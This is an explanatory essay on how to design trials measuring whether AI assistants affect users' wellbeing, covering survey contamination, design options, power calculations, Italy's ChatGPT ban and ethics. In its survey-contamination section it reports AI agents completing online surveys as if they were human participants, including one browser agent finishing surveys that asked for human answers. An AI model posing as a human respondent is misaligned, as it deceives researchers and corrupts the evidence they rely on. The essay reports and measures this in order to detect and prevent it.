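Participants in an online trial can ask an assistant to answer the surveys for them. In a deactivation experiment, the blocker makes this difficult for the people taking the long break but not for the control group. The two groups' answers could then differ even if going without AI had no effect on their lives.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish people who use AI to help with their answers from AI agents that complete whole surveys by themselves. People seem to use this help fairly often, at least for written answers. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific, the site where Zhao and colleagues found their participants. About 9% gave answers they had apparently not typed, despite measures to deter this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A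 Penny for Your Prompts*, flagged 8% of a small group on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site where people do small online tasks for money.

Estimates of how many survey responses come from AI agents conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found agents in at most 1% of responses on every platform except Mechanical Turk. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific funded that study and built the detection tool it used. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

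The direction of the bias depends on the AI's answers, which differ between models. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) asked three models to fill in a short loneliness scale as members of the public in four European countries. For people aged 65 and over in France, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra gave an average loneliness score of 5.19, compared with a real average of 4.06. That is about 0.7 standard deviations too high, based on the spread implied by the published margins of error. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave an average of 3.40 for the same group, about 0.4 standard deviations too low. Terra's error was much smaller for young adults.

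Models' answers also depend on how researchers present the questions. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, O'Malley (2026) found that four older models reported far fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression when they saw a whole questionnaire than when they saw one question at a time. Even when they saw the whole questionnaire, their average scores ranged from 5.6 to 11.2, compared with about 3 in the general population.

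Suppose that 9% of the answers in the one-day group come from an AI, and none in the two-week group:

| | Two-week group's loneliness | One-day group's loneliness | Apparent effect of the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| The break does nothing, and AI answers are 0.7 SD too lonely | 0 | 0.09 × 0.7 = +0.06 | −0.06 SD |
| The break lowers loneliness by 0.06 SD, and AI answers are 0.7 SD too low | −0.06 | 0.09 × −0.7 = −0.06 | 0 |

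In the first row, AI-written answers create an effect more than half as large as the published one. In the second, they hide a real effect. Adjusting for people's answers before the break wouldn't fix this, because both groups could use AI then, so the two-week group's average would change when the blocker came on even if nobody felt any different.

This probably isn't what happened in the ChatGPT trial. The 9% refers to written answers, and ticking a box on a loneliness scale is quicker than asking ChatGPT for the answer. Xu and Malkin found that people who seemed to use AI also answered most of the multiple-choice opinion questions differently, but about 41 of those 46 people came from Mechanical Turk, so the difference may reflect the platform. The 46 also did worse than others on a comprehension question that chatbots answer easily, which suggests that some were clicking at random. If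 an AI completed 1% of the loneliness scales, the bias would be less than 0.01 SD. To produce the whole published effect, it would have had to complete about 14%, with every answer as far off as in the first row.

Researchers would struggle to detect AI-generated answers afterwards. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), six models predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people, and their predictions varied 24% to 60% less than the people's own answers. But if 9% of a group used such a model to answer, the spread of the group's scores would shrink by only about 4%, too little to notice in a trial of this size. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that software for spotting AI-written text did little better than chance when an agent imitated a particular respondent. Detection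 based on how the agent behaved across the survey worked better.

Preventing AI use is more promising. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI, they flagged none of them, compared with four of 50 without the request. A difference that small could be due to chance. The request also stopped some agents from completing the survey. Claude's browser agent completed the ordinary survey in 5 of 10 attempts when just told to fill it in, but refused all 30 times when the survey asked for human answers. Perplexity's agent still finished 7 times out of 30.

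In a deactivation experiment, participants in both arms have already installed the blocker, so researchers can also set it to block assistants for everyone while a survey is open. Participants could still use an assistant on their phones, so it would help to record pasted text and to interview a few randomly chosen participants from each arm by video.

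## Feasible study designs and a worked example

No affordable trial can guard against all of these problems, so researchers have to choose a design that suits their question.

| Design | What it estimates | Who can run it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay people to stop | Effect of losing access, for people who would stop for the payment | Any research team | Payments to participants |
| Offer free subscriptions at random | Effect of use, for people who use the product because it is free | Any team, though usage records help | Subscriptions, large samples |
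| Limit certain hours or uses | Effect of that kind of use | Researchers, schools, employers | Monitoring |
| Hold back a feature at random | Effect of the feature on people who have everything else | Developers | Surveys, a slower launch |
| Remove the assistant from whole groups | Effect of nobody in the group having it | Schools, employers | Large samples, lost work |
| Study a ban or an outage | Effect of a sudden loss that many people share | Anyone with data from before it | Little money, but no control over timing |

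### Taking access away or giving it away

Paying people to stop using an assistant is the most direct way to measure what established users get from it, and it doesn't require a developer's help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paying all 625 participants the full amount would have cost about $40,000. The main drawback is that the trial excludes people who would refuse the payment.

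Offering free subscriptions avoids this, because nobody has to give anything up. But some people won't use the subscription, and some people who aren't offered one will buy it anyway. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the offer's effect on the outcome by its effect on use, which is the same instrumental-variable ratio that gives the complier effect in a deactivation experiment.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used this method at 66 large firms. Half of 7,137 workers, chosen at random, received a licence for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email, documents and meetings. Microsoft's software recorded how the workers spent their time over six months. Offering a licence cut time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. The estimated cut was 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had a licence.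 Dividing 1.3 by 3.6 implies that licences raised the share of these regular users by about 36 percentage points.

The larger figure depends on the researchers' cutoff for Copilot use. It assumes that a licence saved no time for anyone who used Copilot in fewer than half of the weeks, yet the average licensed worker used it in 41% of them. If people just below the cutoff also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. Over 90% of licensed workers used Copilot at least once, so counting any use would give an estimate of only about 1.4 hours.

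Low uptake also makes small effects on wellbeing very hard to detect. Suppose free subscriptions raise the share of people who use an assistant daily from 30% to 50%, and daily use improves life satisfaction by 0.10 SD. The offer would then improve average life satisfaction by only 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD, and a trial would need about 39,000 people in each arm to detect that reliably. Most people can already use a free assistant, so the trial would mainly measure what the paid version adds.

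The design works better when a product is new to people and addresses a problem they have. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, studied access to an AI mental health app among 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. The trial's registration, *Digital Mental Health Care*, describes a random offer of premium access, with surveys after about four weeks, eight weeks and six months. Access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations over six months. A general-purpose assistant would probably have a smaller average effect, because most of its users aren't in distress and don't use it as therapy.

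### Limiting one use, or holding back one feature

Many people who would refuse to give up an assistant might agree to restrict it. The caterer needs hers for quotes, but she might accept $20 to go without it after 10 p.m. for a month. A trial of that restriction would include people who would refuse full withdrawal, and it would test the late-night use that seems most likely to harm her. The trial would miss part of the effect if she asked about her message to her sister at 9 p.m. instead.

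In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic and write an essay, and allowed only some of them to use AI. Supervisors watched the students, and the researchers checked chat records. Students with access scored 0.25 SD higher on a test they took without AI, and the advantage lasted for at least a week. Since 69% of them had used AI, compared with almost nobody in the other group, the estimated effect of using it was 0.25 / 0.69 ≈ 0.36 SD. Students with access also enjoyed the task 13% more. These results concern one supervised task, so a student who uses AI to avoid her coursework all term could still learn less.

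Developers can easily randomise features. When a company launches a memory feature, for example, it can withhold it from 1% of users for six months and survey both groups. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) illustrates the data available to developers. Alongside the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, the paper used automated classification of more than 3 million conversations, surveys of over 4,000 users and three months of records from about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode.

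Such an experiment has usage records for everyone but wellbeing scores only for people who answer a survey. If a feature changed life satisfaction by 0.02 SD and 2% of users answered, the developer would have to invite about 2 million people per group to detect it. Large developers have enough users for this, but the feature could also affect who answers, and inviting more people wouldn't remove that bias.

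### Removing an assistant from whole groups

When Dillon and colleagues randomised individuals, licensed workers spent less time on email but no less time in meetings, which, unlike email, they couldn't change by themselves. Only about 12% of the median worker's close colleagues had a licence, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of licensing whole teams.

Randomising whole teams would show this, but it requires a larger sample. Members of the same team tend to have similar wellbeing, so each extra member provides less information than a stranger would. The sample grows by a factor of

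1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the size of the team and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in wellbeing that lies between teams. With teams of 20 and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A trial that needed 1,570 individuals in each arm would need about 3,060 people, or 153 teams. An employer would have to accept slower work in all the teams without AI, so this design is more practical where an organisation is already introducing an assistant and can randomise which teams get it first.

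### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A government can remove an assistant from far more people than researchers can. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023. It allowed the service to return on 28 April, according to Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Nobody chose to take part, so the ban affected even people who would have refused any payment to stop. Researchers compared changes in Italy with changes elsewhere:

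effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in comparison countries

If Italian programmers' output fell by 5% in April and French programmers' output fell by 2%, the estimated effect would be −3 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that output in both countries would have changed by the same percentage without the ban.

Most of the studies used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined more than 8,000 users and reported that Italian output fell by about 50% over the first two working days, then recovered. That figure covers releases (finished versions of software) by users who listed an organisation on their profile. Releases are rare, so the chance of a release on a given day fell by only about 1.2 percentage points. Total activity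 did not change significantly.

The result disappeared in a larger sample. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces their earlier paper, covered more than 36,000 users over the first four working days of the ban and found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, while experienced ones closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't easily spot.

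Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period in *Beyond Code* and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, reviews, discussions and other kinds of knowledge sharing rose by 9.6%. Programming projects take weeks, so four days may have been too short to show a loss. But a longer period also gives other changes in Italy more time to affect the results.

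A serious weakness of all these estimates is that they include tens of thousands of people but only one country with a ban, so anything else that affected Italian programmers that month could be mistaken for an effect of losing ChatGPT. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues reduced this problem in *The impact of generative AI on information processing* by comparing financial analysts who covered the same company. Analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than those abroad, and their writing showed fewer signs of AI use.

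The ban was also easy to get around. In Italy, use of the anonymous browser Tor jumped, and so did Google searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Claude, Google's Bard and GitHub's coding assistant remained available. The studies therefore measured the effect of losing one replaceable product, at a time when assistants were far less capable than they are now.

All of these studies measured work, so they don't show whether the ban made Italians feel better or worse. To find out, researchers would have needed mood ratings from before the ban. They could prepare for another ban by paying a few thousand people in several countries to report their mood and AI use every week. They could also use this panel to study outages, although a three-hour outage would show only how much people depended on the service that afternoon.

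### A trial that combines mood and money

Suppose a university team wants to know whether assistants benefit people who already use them regularly. Paid withdrawal suits this question best, and the team can improve on earlier trials by having every participant take a four-week break, with the breaks starting at different times.

| Weeks | Early group | Late group | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
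| 1–2 | Uses assistants | Uses assistants | Starting wellbeing, expected effect of a break, first price |
| 3–6 | **Stops** | Uses assistants | Daily mood, second price in week 6 |
| 7–14 | Uses assistants | Uses assistants | Daily mood, postponed work, third price in week 14 |
| 15–18 | Uses assistants | **Stops** | Daily mood |

In the first two weeks, every participant goes one day without AI assistants, as in the 2018 Facebook trial. They then state the smallest payment they would accept to give up assistants in weeks 19 to 22, and answer the same question again in weeks 6 and 14. For one in every 20 participants, the researchers put one of these answers into effect, using a randomly drawn offer.

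After stating the first price, each person is offered money to take a four-week break from the assistant during the trial. A randomly chosen two-thirds are offered $150 and the rest $600, regardless of the price they named. Those who accept are told that they will be randomly assigned to stop in either weeks 3 to 6 or weeks 15 to 18. Both groups receive the same sums on the same dates, so neither extra money nor disappointment can explain a difference between them, and both have the same reason to keep answering surveys.

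The higher offer brings in people who value their assistants more. Suppose that, of 2,700 people who would take part for $600, 1,800 would also do it for $150. All 1,800 enter, along with the third of the other 900 who are offered $600, which makes 2,100 participants. Each of those 300 extra people counts three times in the analysis, to also represent the 600 who were offered only $150. This weighting reduces precision, so the 2,100 participants provide about as much information as 1,620 with equal weights. The results wouldn't cover people who would refuse even $600, but their stated prices would at least show how many there are.

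The break covers every assistant on phones and computers. During the break, the researchers count the AI answers people still see in search results, and each evening they ask participants what they did instead of using an assistant and what they put off. They also record which participants have employers who expect them to use AI. Everyone does a short task without AI, and the researchers block assistants for both groups while a survey is open. The main outcome should be a single measure chosen in advance, such as average daily mood during weeks 3 to 6. An average over weeks 3 to 14 would show whether postponed work cancelled out any benefit.

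### How many people the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and at most a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in SD units, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.30 SD requires about 175 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, a third as large, requires nine times as many, or about 1,570 per group.

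Measuring wellbeing beforehand reduces the number, because much of the difference between people at the end was already there at the start. If starting and final scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the starting scores multiplies the sample by 1 − r². Other features of the trial increase it:

| Step | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, effect of 0.10 SD | 15.7 / 0.10² | 1,570 |
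| Adjust for starting wellbeing, r = 0.8 | × 0.36 | 565 |
| Allow for 15% of the early group not stopping | ÷ 0.85² | 782 |
| Weight people who needed the higher offer | × 1.3 | 1,017 |
| Allow for 20% dropping out | ÷ 0.80 | 1,271 |

The trial therefore needs about 2,540 participants, who would be paid an average of $343 each for the break, or up to $870,000 in total. If the researchers offered everyone $150 instead, they would need about 1,960 people and $290,000. Including people who value assistants more would triple the cost, but without them the researchers couldn't find out whether those with the most to lose are better off.

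A correlation of 0.8 may be optimistic for mood, though averaging many daily ratings helps. With a correlation of 0.5, the trial would need more than twice as many people. In the 2026 break from AI, repeated surveys and adjustment for starting scores gave about the same precision as a single comparison with three times as many participants, which is close to what a correlation of 0.8 would give.

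Recruiting more people is easier when they don't have to give anything up. In *Pre-Analysis Plan*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) planned for 10,000 French adults, expected 20% to drop out and calculated that they could detect an effect of 0.06 SD. However, larger samples don't solve differential attrition.

### What the possible results would mean

The most informative comparison is between the change in wellbeing and the change in price, each measured against the late group.

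| Wellbeing without the assistant | Price after the break | Explanation it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Habit or mistaken predictions had inflated the price | Which of the two it was, and whether people found a substitute they prefer |
| Rises | Holds | People value something that the wellbeing questions miss, or fear being left out | Whether a strong habit outlasted the break, or people felt better because they expected to |
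| Falls | Falls | The assistant helps, but is easier to replace than people thought | Whether wellbeing would have recovered in a longer break |
| Falls | Holds | The assistant benefits its users | How much of the loss comes from withdrawal, faded skills or an employer's targets |

The other measurements can narrow these explanations. If the caterer's mood dips in the first week and recovers by the fourth, a fading habit is more likely than a lasting loss. If she feels better and asks for less money, her diary may show that she has switched to her accounting software. If she feels better but her price stays the same, researchers can ask what she would pay to have all caterers give up assistants together. A high figure would suggest that she keeps her assistant mainly because her rivals have them.

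If a participant's price fell in week 6 but recovered by week 14, that would suggest the break weakened a habit, which then returned. If it stayed low after eight weeks of normal access, she probably learned something about what the assistant was worth to her. A finding of no clear change in wellbeing would also be useful, because the margin of error would be about 0.07 SD, small enough to make an average effect of 0.10 SD unlikely.

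Researchers shouldn't replace the wellbeing measure with a question about whether people enjoy using the assistant. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that people in the French trial who were assigned to have personal conversations with AI rated them as pleasant. They nevertheless became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more meals alone. Fréget and colleagues had predicted that people might want more money to give up AI even if their wellbeing didn't improve.

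### When stopping could do real harm

A month without an assistant would be a serious problem for some people. A blind person may use one to read her post, someone with dyslexia may need it to write to his employer, and a freelancer may have promised work that she can't finish without it. Researchers should ask about such uses before they make an offer. Where possible, they should exempt the essential use from the block instead of excluding the person. They should also report how many people they excluded and why.

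People who use an assistant to cope with distress need particular care. If access to a mental health app can improve symptoms by 0.3 SD, taking similar support away might do comparable harm. A safer study would offer these people something extra, such as a better tool or regular contact with a counsellor.

Generous payments also create a risk, because $600 could persuade someone who is behind on rent to take part even if she might lose her biggest client. Before randomization, participants should confirm that they could manage a break in either period. They should also be able to unblock their assistants immediately, without giving a reason or losing the money they have earned so far. Researchers can keep surveying those who do, so that they stay in the analysis. The researchers should also decide in advance how large a fall in mood would prompt a call from a clinician, and when they would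 stop the trial.

Holding back a feature raises a question of consent, because users may not know they are in an experiment. A developer can reasonably delay a new way to organise chats for some people, but it shouldn't withhold a feature it already believes protects users in a crisis. It should also ask people before linking their usage to their answers about loneliness or depression.

### What outside researchers need from developers

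A university team could run the four-week trial with its own blocking software, but the software would miss some use on phones and second accounts. Developers could fix this by letting participants request a pause that applies to their account on every device. With each participant's permission, developers could also give the researchers the dates and amounts of use and the model used. The researchers wouldn't have to read any conversations, but they would need a guarantee that they could publish whatever they found.

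Three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, have already designed their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could review the results only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people misuse Claude, and the groups were free to publish inconvenient findings. The groups never saw the conversations. Claude answered their questions about each one, and they received only the percentage in each category.

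This protects privacy but makes mistakes hard to catch. The groups tested their questions on a public set of chats, where they could check the answers, but some of those questions produced misleading categories when applied to real Claude conversations. Anthropic also found the process slow and expensive, and hasn't decided how far it can expand. Percentages also can't show whether the people who stopped using Claude became happier, which is the bigger limitation for a wellbeing trial.

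Anthropic has separately offered $5 million for independent research on wellbeing, along with access to its models and technical help. The grants are for open-source tests of how models respond, for instance when a user's distress emerges gradually over a long conversation. Such tests can identify bad replies before a model is released, but they can't measure what happens to the user afterwards. Measuring that would require developers to support trials with real people and let participants share their own records.
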